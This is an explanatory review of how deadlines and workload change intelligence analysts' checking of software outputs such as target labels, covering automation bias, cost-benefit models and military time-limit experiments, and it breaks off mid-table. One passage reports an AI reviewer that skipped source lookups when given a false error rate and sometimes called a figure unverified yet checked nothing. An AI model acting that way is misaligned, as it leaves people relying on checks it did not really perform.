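# How time pressure and workload affect analysts' checking of machine outputs

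## What it means to verify a machine output, and how researchers measure it

Intelligence analysts turn satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted messages and public posts into judgements that commanders and officials act on. Software now does part of that work before an analyst sees anything, by drawing boxes around vehicles in imagery, ranking possible targets and drafting summaries of long reports. A *machine output* is anything of this kind that a system gives an analyst to use. Some of these outputs are wrong, and the analyst usually has to catch them, though he or she may have a deadline, a queue of other items, or both.

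One question is whether time pressure makes analysts check machine outputs less than they otherwise would. Another is whether there is now so much sensor and open-source data that accepting outputs unchecked has become normal practice, regardless of what anyone intended. The answers can differ. Analysts might check somewhat less under a deadline but still check most of what they use, or there might be too much data for even an unhurried analyst to check the outputs.

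Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, writes that no workforce can keep pace unaided with the imagery that sensors now collect. Yet Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, also describes American analysts who still scan images by hand, validate their conclusions personally and treat automation as advice. By this account, the volume of imagery had not led analysts to accept machine outputs without checking, at least in American imagery analysis at the start of 2026. Pierson thinks this is a mistake, and wants machine detection to be the default and manual scanning an exception that someone has to justify. Pierson bases this policy argument on long experience, not on counts of how often analysts check.

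### One flagged vehicle

*Verification* means consulting evidence independent of a machine's output before accepting or rejecting that output. For example, if software labels a vehicle in a satellite image as a missile launcher, an analyst who only reads the software's confidence score hasn't verified the label, because the score comes from the same calculation as the label.

The quickest way to verify a machine output is to look at the raw image. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) used software to search about 88,600 square kilometres of south-eastern China and list roughly 2,100 places that might be missile sites. A reviewer saw a picture of each place and pressed one key to accept it or another to reject it. Four novices, three students and one recent graduate, reviewed the whole list in 42 minutes on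 average, or about 1.2 seconds per candidate. Three students with several hundred hours of imagery experience needed about 57 hours to search an equivalent area by eye, and the two groups were about equally accurate.

A second or so per look is probably close to the minimum. The interface was built only for this task, and just 15 of the 2,100 candidates were real sites, so most decisions were quick rejections. Even so, one novice rejected four of the 15. Identifying a single vehicle can require a much closer look. For general analysis, as Pierson points out, it is often enough to know that an object is a tank or a truck, but a targeting decision may depend on telling a T-72 tank from a T-90.

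The analyst could also compare earlier images of the same spot to see whether the vehicle was there last week and what stood around it. With a good archive, this might take minutes. It is often necessary, because Marcum and colleagues warn that a single high-resolution image often cannot distinguish an active missile site from an inactive or abandoned one, since crews move launchers between sites or park them inside nearby buildings.

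The analyst can also check a second source, such as a radar image, an intercepted radio signal or a report from someone on the ground. If this requires a new satellite pass, the wait can be hours, and the launcher may have driven off by then. But a second source provides more independent evidence. A good decoy can fool both the software and a person looking at the same picture, but it is less likely to fool someone listening for the crew's radio traffic. In deciding how far to check a flag, the analyst has to weigh the delay and effort against the consequences of being wrong.

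### The vocabulary

The *reliability* of the software is the share of cases in which its output is correct. *Reliance* means acting in line with the output, whether it is right or wrong, so an analyst who accepts a correct label has relied on it without making a mistake. *Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong output when available evidence would have shown the error. An analyst who accepts a wrong "launcher" label has made a mistake, but it is not over-reliance if the raw image, the archive and every other available source also pointed to a launcher.

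A *commission error* is following a machine output that is wrong, such as accepting the label "launcher" when the vehicle is really a fuel lorry. An *omission error* is missing something because the software did not flag it, such as a real launcher under netting a kilometre away that has no box drawn around it. The missile-site search included a clear example of an omission error. The software detected one true site with a confidence of 99.999%, but a later filtering step discarded it as an isolated hit, so none of the six people who reviewed the list (the novices and two more experienced reviewers) saw it. Checking the flagged candidates more carefully would not have recovered the site. This limitation matters more as the share of imagery that people never open grows.

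Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment that produced both errors. Eighty undergraduates worked on a simulated flying task, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. About half had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, against 0.18 for students working without one. On six others the aid gave a wrong instruction, which students followed an average of 3.92 times, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Despite these errors, students with the aid gave more correct responses over all 100 events (about 89, against 84 for those without it).

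*Automation bias* is the tendency to use a machine output as a substitute for one's own search for and weighing of evidence. *Complacency* is monitoring an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Some researchers infer complacency whenever a person misses a machine's failure. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, call this somewhat circular, since it defines the behaviour by its supposed result. Researchers can instead compare how often someone monitors with how often they ought to. An analyst who samples one label in fifty, from software that errs once in ten thousand, may be checking often enough and still miss an error.

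Complacency also differs from trust. Merritt and colleagues argue that other work can draw a person's attention away from an automated system even when the person doesn't much trust it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of checking.

*Time pressure* means having less time for a decision than the person would otherwise take. *Workload* is the total demand of a person's current tasks, whether or not there is a deadline. An analyst who has one flagged vehicle to assess and ninety seconds before a pilot needs an answer is under time pressure but has a light workload. An analyst on a night shift who is watching four video feeds, logging ship movements and answering a colleague's questions, with nothing due until morning, has a heavy workload but no pressing deadline. In real operations the two often occur together, because a long queue leaves little time for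 each item. If an experiment changes both at once, researchers cannot tell which one affected the checking.

### Agreement and errors

The easiest measure is agreement, meaning how often a person's final answer matches the machine's. Researchers can calculate it from any system that stores decisions, but it doesn't show how the person reached the answer. If the software is always right, an analyst who studies each image carefully and one who presses "accept" without looking can leave identical records.

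Researchers can learn more by planting wrong outputs and counting how many people follow them, as Skitka did. They must know the right answer to do this, which is routine in a laboratory but much rarer in a war. The method also doesn't show what caused each error, which is a serious problem when people work under a deadline.

In a hypothetical case, software flags 100 vehicles as launchers and is right about 80 of them. An analyst opens the raw image of each vehicle and accepts the flag unless she sees something else in it. She does this once with no time limit and once with five seconds per image.

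| | No deadline | Five seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images opened | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Correct flags accepted | 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong flags accepted (commission errors) | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Agreement with the software | 80% | 88% |

Agreement has gone up and commission errors have tripled, yet she consulted the independent evidence every time. With only five seconds to look, she was worse at telling a lorry from a launcher. She might have mistaken the same 12 vehicles for launchers even if the software had never flagged them. If haste had also led her to reject 20 of the 80 real launchers, she would have accepted 60 correct flags and 12 wrong ones, and agreement would instead have fallen to 72% with no change in her checking.

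Experiments benefit from a comparison group that does the same task under the same time limit without the machine, which shows how much the deadline alone harms performance. It also helps to record directly which evidence each person opened.

### Recording what people open

Eye trackers provide one such record. Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which people who missed a machine's failures had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed its work. The team's own data are questionnaire answers from 475 online workers. A cheaper method than eye tracking is to hide the evidence until someone asks for it.

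Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured verification with a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system runs automatically until a fault occurs, such as a stuck valve or a failed sensor. An alarm then comes on, and an automated aid proposes a diagnosis. The operator can order a repair based on that diagnosis or first check it against tank levels, flow rates and history graphs. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, then shows for ten seconds. The software logs every click.

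The researchers determined in advance which readings a person needs to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults require two readings, moderately difficult ones require three or four, and the hardest require two readings plus two test adjustments to the system. The main score is the share of these necessary checks that the operator completes between the alarm and the first repair order. A looser score covers every reading that would have been useful. Verification time is the time from the alarm to the first repair order. Operators also had to note the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. Between blocks, they rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales.

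In the first experiment, 42 engineering students worked with some version of the aid and 14 worked without it. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could fail and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong. Over those 18 faults, the students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, while still completing about 93.5% of the necessary checks. Even so, 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 students without the aid identified the same fault correctly.

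According to the log, only seven of those 18 had skipped necessary evidence. The other 11 had opened everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong, which is a problem for measuring checking by counting clicks. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each contradictory reading, but those who missed it did not.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and the researchers asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the aid. Six of them had not opened all the necessary evidence. Of the other five, four could not correctly report what they had seen, and one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. In *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper on the same experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey call these incomplete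 checking, "looking-but-not-seeing" and the discounting of contrary evidence. Eleven people are too few to show how common each is, but in the group's earlier studies, too, up to half of those who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it.

The same thing could easily happen with images. Marcum and colleagues note that people reviewing pictures in rapid succession tend to fall into repetitive keystrokes, and they gave their reviewers a key for going back to correct mistakes. A log of opened images therefore sets only an upper limit on how much checking took place, because a reviewer may open an image without paying attention to it.

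Verification time is even harder to interpret. In the first experiment of Manzey and colleagues, students with the most automated version of the aid decided faster than those with the least automated one, though they completed about the same share of the necessary checks except on the hardest faults. In the second, students who had seen the aid fail early on opened more of the necessary readings than those who had not (97.4% against 92.0%) without taking measurably longer. Neither experiment varied the time limit. A deadline shortens the time available by definition, so a fall in verification time under a deadline doesn't show that people opened less. To find out whether pressure reduces checking, researchers have to vary the deadline or the workload and measure whether the share of evidence opened changes.

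## Why pressure should change how much people check

Checking a machine output takes time from an analyst's other work in exchange for some chance of avoiding a mistake, so an analyst who thoroughly checks every output isn't necessarily doing the job well. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) applied this trade-off to AI advice. Earlier theories had suggested that people more or less inevitably accept wrong advice, either because it anchors their thinking or because they dislike mental effort. If people instead weigh the time and effort of checking against its benefits, they should check less under pressure, because the time is then harder to spare.

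### What a check is worth

Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, and L the loss if nobody finds it. The check takes t minutes, and λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the value of a minute to other work. The check pays when

p × d × L > λ × t

The left side is the average loss the check prevents, and the right side is what the analyst could have achieved on other work in the same minutes. If we set λ to 1 for a quiet shift, an L of 200 means that a missed error does as much damage as losing 200 minutes of work on such a shift.

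Suppose labelling software is wrong 5% of the time (p = 0.05) and each accepted error causes a loss of 200 (L = 200). The average loss from accepting a label without a check is then 10. A full check, such as going through archive images of the same spot, takes four minutes and finds 80% of errors, so it prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8. A brief check, such as looking at the raw image, takes one minute and finds 30% of errors, so it prevents an average loss of 3. The net value of each check is the loss it prevents minus the value of the time it takes.

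| | Net value | At λ = 1 | At λ = 2.5 | At λ = 4 | Errors missed per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check | 8 − 4λ | 4 | −2 | −8 | 1 |
| Brief check | 3 − λ | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The full check is best when 8 − 4λ is greater than 3 − λ, that is, when λ is below 5/3. Between 5/3 and 3, the brief check is best, although a full check is still better than none while λ is below 2. Above 3, neither check is worthwhile, and it is sensible to accept the label without checking it.

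So pressure may first make checks shallower and only later end them. The shallower checks are easy to overlook because a log would still record that the analyst opened the raw image every time. But when she switches from full checks to brief ones, missed errors rise from 1 to 3.5 per hundred.

A queue implies a value of λ, even though analysts don't keep one in mind. If 100 labels are waiting and the analyst has 400 minutes, she can check all of them fully. With 250 minutes, she does best to check half fully and half briefly, and with 100 minutes she should check every label briefly. With 50 minutes, she should check half briefly and leave the rest unchecked. An extra minute is worth 5/3 to her when she would use it to upgrade brief checks to full ones, and 3 when she would use it to briefly check labels that would otherwise go unchecked.

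A deadline on a single item works differently, because it limits t directly. With ninety seconds left, a four-minute check is impossible even if the analyst has nothing else to do. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and verify the result. When time or attention is capped in the model, some workers who would have done the task by hand hand it over without verifying the result. They no longer have the capacity to do it themselves, and they are too poor at spotting errors for verification to be worthwhile. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi call this rational over-delegation.

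### Whether shallow checks come first

In practice, checks can vary in length and aren't limited to two options. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present. If a minute is worth λ, and ignoring repairs, the best checking time is κ × ln(pL/κλ), or zero when that is negative. Setting κ at 2.5 minutes roughly reproduces the two checks above. The analyst should then spend about 3.5 minutes per label when λ is 1, 1.7 minutes when it is 2, and none when it reaches 4.

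This gradual decline depends on the first minute of checking being the most productive. Huang and colleagues assume it is, reasoning that early checks catch the obvious errors and deeper ones require recomputation or an expert's help. That seems right for many tasks, but not all. If a brief check found only 15% of errors, it would prevent a loss of 1.5 per minute, compared with 2 per minute for the full check. The brief check would then never be the best choice, and the analyst would go straight from full checks to none when λ reached 2. Telling an active missile site from an abandoned one may be such a task, since a single image often isn't enough to distinguish them.

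A little evidence supports each pattern. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) reports how participants in hackathons (short programming contests) described their use of AI. Some preferred to accept code in small chunks that they could review, but under time pressure they took larger chunks and checked them less closely. This evidence is self-reported and has no comparison group.

Lijo found checking that was closer to all-or-nothing, though the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, instead of a person. It reviewed financial briefs containing nine figures and could look up the source of each. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, which makes a complete check worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. In 96% of 120 reviews, the model looked up either all nine sources or none. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single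 lookup would have caught about a third of the errors.

The formula also leaves out the effect of pressure on d. Pressure can lower d because a hurried check finds fewer errors, so the same check becomes less useful just as each minute becomes more valuable. The formula also omits the risk that a check leads someone to reject a correct output. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an older analysis of whether a person or a machine should detect faults, counts false alarms as well as misses. In the example, 95 labels in 100 are correct. If a brief check made the analyst wrongly reject 2% of those, at a loss of 50 each, that would cancel nearly a third of the check's value.

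### Limited attention

People under pressure may check less without weighing whether checking is worthwhile. According to the attention account, tasks compete for limited attention, and an automated task tends to get less of it because it appears to need no supervision. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also argued that automation bias depends partly on the same attentional processes.

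Some of the students in Manzey and colleagues' life-support simulation opened every reading that contradicted the aid, but followed the aid anyway. A shortage of attention could explain why checking didn't help them. The formula explains this less well, because these students had already made the effort to check.

The idea that competing tasks draw attention away from checking applies more naturally to workload than to deadlines, since a deadline on a single flag adds no second task.

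*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* offers a related explanation. It simulates an operator who becomes complacent by learning not to respond while the automation is running. Returning control to the operator from time to time reduces this complacency. If this explanation is right, some of the failure to check during a busy shift is a habit learned on earlier, quieter ones.

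### Advice as evidence or as a trigger

In evidence-accumulation models of decision-making, a person keeps a running tally for each possible answer. Evidence adds to the tallies at different speeds, and the first tally to reach a threshold determines the response. Suppose an unaided analyst must decide whether a vehicle in an image is a lorry or a launcher, and it is a lorry. The image adds 10 points a second to "lorry" and 7 to "launcher". If the threshold is 60, the analyst answers "lorry" after six seconds.

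Now the software wrongly labels the vehicle a launcher. The label might only slow the tally for "lorry" to 8 points a second, an effect researchers call inhibition. The analyst still gets it right, but needs 7.5 seconds. Alternatively, the label might add 4 points a second to the tally for "launcher", which researchers call excitation. That tally then reaches 60 first, after about 5.5 seconds, and the analyst chooses "launcher". With inhibition, the advice influences a judgement that still depends on the image, whereas with enough excitation it comes close to triggering the response.

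Loft and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, fitted such a model to people deciding whether pairs of aircraft were on course to come too close. People mostly treated an aid that was right 75% of the time as an advisor, but an aid that was right 95% of the time added evidence directly. People took longer to correctly overrule bad advice than to make matched decisions without an aid. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* summarises this line of work and reports that people rely mainly on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better. This roughly matches what the cost-benefit formula would recommend, although the models don't assume that people calculate anything. In an experiment reported in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, evidence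 built up at the same rate whether the advice came from an AI or a human, so the process does not seem specific to machines.

People in a hurry settle for less evidence, which these models represent as a lower threshold. Whether this gives the machine's advice more influence should depend on what people take in first. An analyst sees a red box on an image almost at once, but may need several seconds to interpret the vehicle inside it. An analyst who responds after two seconds would then be relying mostly on the box.

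### Estimates that go stale

The formula needs a value for p, which people have to estimate. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed data from 240 students who classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that its next answer would be right. On average, their estimates lagged behind the aid's true reliability, even with this feedback.

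The model that fitted best overall has two running estimates, and each moves part of the way towards the latest result. On average, the slow one moved between 1% and 4% of the way, and the fast one between 11% and 44%. People relied on the slow estimate unless the two differed widely, as happens when the aid suddenly gets worse.

These students had only one task. Strickland and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that busier operators may stop tracking the aid's performance and fall back on their earlier estimate, "essentially pausing learning". If so, pressure would also cause problems after it ends, because an analyst would come out of a busy week with an outdated idea of how good the software is.

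An analyst who doesn't check may also get no feedback to learn from. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates agents that learn the truth about an AI system only when they verify its answers. Using answers without verifying them gives the agents a vaguer and more optimistic impression. When Biswas let the agents see how often their peers accepted answers unchecked, doing the same became more attractive, and the average over-reliance score rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Because the agents follow rules that Biswas wrote, the simulation shows how unchecked acceptance could spread through a team but doesn't measure how often it does.

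### Ignoring the advice instead

Deadlines could plausibly have the opposite effect, because advice takes time to read, understand and compare with the evidence. If an analyst needs eight seconds to judge an image and five to read a recommendation, she can't do both in ten. If she trusts her own eye more, she will skip the recommendation and so rely less on the machine under pressure. Some experiments with time limits have produced this result.

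Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, show that advice can slow people down even when it is only a one-word suggestion. They asked students to sort shapes into circles and ellipses, with or without an aid. Students took longer to give correct answers with an aid that was right half the time than with no aid, even though such an aid is no better than a coin toss and they could have ignored it. An aid that was right 82% of the time made no significant difference to speed. Correct answers took longer when the aids were wrong. These decisions took under two seconds and the time limit never changed, so the experiment doesn't show that hurried people avoid the delay that advice can cause.

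When people see the AI's advice probably matters too. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) predicted that time pressure would increase over-reliance when people see the advice first, but not necessarily when they see it after making their own judgement. In pilot studies, many participants said they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily, so an average across such a group could hide two opposite responses to a deadline.

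The argument works best when the advice appears beside evidence that the analyst would look at anyway, and less well when software determines what she sees. She can disregard a label on an image in front of her, but if she opens only the top fifty images in a ranked list, she has already relied on the ranking. If the machine output is a draft summary of a 200-page report, ignoring the summary means reading the report, which is the slowest option.

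### Sensible acceptance and bias

Accepting an output without checking it is not in itself a sign of bias. At λ = 4 in the example, an analyst who accepts every label misses five errors per hundred and is still using her time as well as she can. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) note in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* that some theorists consider it adaptive to verify a historically reliable aid less, even though this leads people to accept its rare errors. People show automation bias when they keep accepting outputs unchecked even where a check would clearly be worth the time.

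*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the right amount of monitoring for a flight simulation with several tasks. By that standard, people whose automation had constant, high reliability divided their attention less well than they could have.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows theoretically that AI advice can worsen even a perfectly rational person's decisions. In its model, people receive the advice before choosing how much effort to spend gathering information themselves. They may gather so much less that their final decision is worse, even though they are better off once the saved effort is counted. Whether that is acceptable depends on who bears the loss from the worse decision, and in intelligence work that is rarely the analyst.

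Huang and colleagues build this gap into their model by giving the worker and the institution different stakes. In the launcher example, suppose the organisation loses 200 from a missed error but the analyst loses only 50, perhaps because nobody will trace it back to her. On a quiet shift, the organisation would want a full check. For her, a full check prevents a loss of 2 at a cost of 4, and a brief one prevents a loss of 0.75 at a cost of 1. Neither is worth it to her, so she checks nothing, even though she has no bias and is under hardly any pressure.

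Accepting labels unchecked is also sensible only if the analyst has a good estimate of p. With λ at 1 and L back at 200, a brief check is worth making unless fewer than 1 label in 60 is wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, she would need to check about 180 labels in a row without finding an error, according to a standard statistical rule that Lijo cites. Those checks would also have to be thorough enough to catch any error, and the software would have to stay as good as it was when she made them.

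### An adversary who changes the odds

In war, an adversary can raise the software's error rate, p, with decoys, camouflage or tampered data, and has every reason to do so quietly. Suppose an analyst sensibly accepts every label at λ = 4, and decoys then raise the error rate from 5% to 25%. The average loss from each unchecked label rises from 10 to 50. A full check would now prevent a loss of 40 and take time worth 16, so accepting every label is no longer sensible, but nothing on her screen looks different.

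Her own experience may not help much. Suppose she has seen the results of 1,000 labels, 95% of them correct, and gives every result equal weight. Twenty new labels with five errors would lower her estimate only to 94.6%. Strickland and colleagues point out that weighting results equally would be a weakness under attack, and that people who give more weight to recent results, as most of the students did, would adapt faster. But she won't adapt faster if she is too busy to notice the results, or has none because she isn't checking. An adversary who can also flood the queue with false targets raises both λ and p.

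Overestimating software's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. In Lijo's model, someone who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses almost five times as much as someone who thinks it is ten times its true value, provided that errors are common enough for both to do some checking. Lijo also told the AI reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error when the true figure was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews it looked up nothing, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. When it knew the true rate, none survived. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. People may well respond differently, but they also often have to rely on someone else for a system's error rate.

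### How experiments could separate the accounts

Most of these accounts predict less checking under pressure, so a drop in checking wouldn't show which one is right. An experiment could help separate them by keeping the deadline fixed and either paying more for each error caught or making the evidence quicker to open. If people skip checks they judge not worth the time, checking should recover. As pressure rises, they should also first drop the checks that find the fewest errors per minute. If pressure instead limits their attention, extra pay should help less, and people should sometimes open the evidence but be unable to report what it showed.

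Researchers can also compare how much people check when they have one task with a deadline and when they have two tasks without one. The attention account predicts that a second task will reduce checking even when there is plenty of time. With only a deadline, people should skip only the checks they don't have time for. If someone has ninety seconds and no other task but accepts the label after twenty seconds without opening the image, they aren't short of time or overloaded.

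Response times can show whether advice works as a trigger. If it does, people who follow wrong advice should do so faster than unaided people make the same mistake, often before opening any evidence. In that case, withholding the advice until people have looked at the evidence should weaken the effect of a deadline. If advice works mainly by inhibition, the damage should appear in the slowest responses, the correct decisions to overrule the advice, because a tight time limit would cut those off first.

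An experimenter could test whether busy people stop learning how reliable an aid is by secretly making it less reliable during a busy period, giving feedback on every item, and then removing the extra work. People who had kept learning would check more as soon as they had time, while those who had stopped would keep trusting the aid until they learned that it had become less reliable. Repeating the experiment with feedback only on the items people check would show how much of this delay comes from missing information.

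Testing the prediction that deadlines make people ignore advice requires varying the format of the advice. The same recommendation, equally reliable, could appear as a coloured box or as a paragraph of text. If reading time is what matters, a tight deadline should make people follow the box more and the paragraph less.

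## Time-limit experiments in simulated military tasks

Researchers have tested the effect of deadlines by having people, mostly students, look for targets or plan strikes with a machine's help. Most of the experiments measured how often people followed the machine, how often they asked for its help, or how well they did. Few recorded whether people consulted other evidence first, so most of their findings about verification are indirect.

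### Searching for targets with a drone

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people detect targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the time people had to evaluate its recommendations. People with less time depended on the aid more. This improved results when the aid was highly reliable, but when it was unreliable, results were worse under time pressure.

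The improvement was partly due to how poorly people did without time pressure. Tunstall and Rice (2013) report in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while people under time pressure tended to follow it and did as well as the aid or better.

Those scores give some evidence of whether people checked the aid's outputs. Someone who copies every output is right as often as the aid. A person scores higher than the aid only by overruling wrong outputs more often than correct ones, and lower only by doing the reverse. So if hurried people outscored the aid, at least some of them were looking at the images and catching errors. An equal score doesn't show whether they checked, because they may have looked at every image or at none.

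A made-up example shows why following the aid more can help. Suppose a person working alone judges 85% of images correctly with plenty of time and 65% in a hurry. With an aid, the person follows it on some images, regardless of whether it is right, and judges the rest by eye.

| | Aid right 95% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, follows the aid on half the images | 90% | 72.5% |
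| Hurried, follows the aid on half the images | 80% | 62.5% |
| Hurried, follows the aid on 90% of the images | 92% | 60.5% |

With the good aid, the hurried person follows the aid more, which raises accuracy by more than their weaker judgement lowers it. With the poor aid, accuracy falls by 12 points, 10 from weaker judgement and 2 from the extra dependence. A drop in performance with an unreliable aid therefore doesn't by itself show that dependence was the main cause.

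The same reasoning fits Tunstall and Rice's own experiment, which varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy, presumably because people who can quickly spot a target themselves gain less from the aid.

Rice and Keller's explanation was that time pressure rushes people's thinking and pushes them towards intuitive decisions. Stress could have the same effect, so McGuire and Bernkopf tested stress without a deadline in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023). Their 80 participants came from the US Naval Postgraduate School, and 75 were on active duty. Each participant predicted the next number in a pattern, saw an AI partner's choice and then gave a final answer. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, although the researchers had described both as about 90% reliable.

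Before the task, some participants went through a procedure that raised their anxiety and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Overall, the procedure didn't change how often they switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. Stress reduced reliance on the better partner among men who didn't know they could earn money for correct answers, but this subgroup was small. If the overall result carries over to searching images, which is a very different task, Rice and Keller's participants probably followed the aid more because they were short of time, not because they were stressed.

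### Planning missile strikes

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, studied a planning task at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Participants had to match Tomahawk cruise missiles on several ships to a list of missions. There were more missions than missiles, and each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. Within those limits, participants were to cover the most important missions first, prefer missiles with a better chance of hitting, and use ships due back in port soonest.

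Participants could build a plan by hand or ask the software for one. The software's plans always met the warhead and navigation rules but were usually not the best available, and the researchers told participants this during training.

The researchers analysed data from 16 people, mostly MIT students, who each did the task twice. In the easier version they had five minutes. The harder version began the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the missions' priorities, leaving a minute and a half to replan.

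As the researchers had predicted, people used the automation more in the version with the late change. The odds of making more calls to it were about twice as high (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Performance did not differ significantly. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to affect performance, or that the extra use of automation made up for it. With so few people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

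The extra calls may also have come from the second plan that the new orders required. Somebody who asked for help once per plan would have made twice as many calls without depending on the software any more than before. The researchers checked that people made similar numbers of calls in the first three and a half minutes of both versions. That makes a difference in the difficulty of the two scenarios unlikely, but it doesn't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of having to plan again. A third version, with the same new orders and five more minutes to carry them out, would have separated them.

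Participants could also ask for a plan and still check it. The closest record of checking was a log of mouse actions, in which the researchers counted three common sequences. In one, a participant chose a criterion, called the automation and then evaluated the match it proposed. Time pressure did not significantly change how often any of the three occurred. The log therefore shows no sign that people stopped evaluating the software's proposals, although it is a crude measure. The experiment couldn't have detected much over-reliance, because the software never broke the rules on warheads and navigation.

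The interviews afterwards suggest that pressure affected people in different ways. Several said they should have used the automation after the new orders arrived, but had been under too much pressure to think straight. Others had refused to use it because they expected to do better by hand or didn't think it was worth learning. One experienced US Air Force officer, who was used to planning flights with a computer, thought the automation's plans were good enough, and the time pressure made little difference to how he worked. The participant with the best score under pressure relied heavily on the automation, asking it for a new plan, but then improved that plan by reassigning a pair of missiles.

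### Limits that made little difference

Some time limits are too loose to put people under much pressure. Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure on Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, asked 24 students at an aeronautical university to review images from a simulated drone. Software put red boxes around the vehicles it classified as targets. It was right either 40% or 80% of the time, and the students didn't know which. They had five or ten seconds to correct the boxes and accept or reject the result, while handling intruding aircraft, proposed route changes and warning lights.

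Students took between 2.4 and 2.8 seconds on average, well within even the five-second limit. They were slightly faster with five seconds than with ten, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment therefore compared two mild limits and provides little evidence about what happens when there isn't time to look.

With the poorer software, the students were right about 85% of the time under either limit. Someone who accepted everything should have scored nearer 40%, so the students were looking for themselves. With the better software, average accuracy was 85.5% at five seconds and 77.8% at ten. This resembles Rice and Keller's finding that time pressure helps when the aid is good, but the support is weak because scores varied so much between students.

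In the simulation, if a student did nothing before time ran out, the system accepted the software's boxes unchanged. This rule means a tighter deadline can increase agreement with the machine without anyone choosing to agree. Most students answered quickly, so this probably happened rarely here. It could happen often in a busy operations room, and a log of final decisions would not show which agreements were deliberate.

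An older US Navy experiment also found little effect from time limits. Kibbe and Weisgerber gave people two, four, six or eight seconds to identify a ship in an infrared image, as described by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997) in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*. Software recommended an answer and was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. The 70% and 90% versions significantly improved people's accuracy, but the time limit made no difference to it.

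Two seconds may be enough to recognise a ship. Or people may have followed the recommendation more as time got shorter, which would have hidden a decline in their own judgement, as in the first column of the table above. Accuracy alone can't show which happened.

### Trained image analysts

Professional analysts might respond differently from students, since they recognise vehicles faster and know how software tends to fail. In 2007, Setter, Marciano and colleagues tested 12 expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force (*The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*). The analysts marked everything they thought was a target in radar images, which look quite unlike photographs and are hard to interpret. Each image held between 10 and 18 objects, some targets and the rest distractors.

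In half the blocks, software had put red rectangles around some of the objects. The researchers told the analysts what share of the rectangles marked real targets, which was 80%, 50% or 33%. Each of these blocks had a matching one with mirror images and no rectangles.

| Share of rectangles that were right | Targets marked, without and with the aid | Distractors marked, without and with the aid |
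|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% and 71% | 18% and 27% |
| 50% | 69% and 69% | 24% and 23% |
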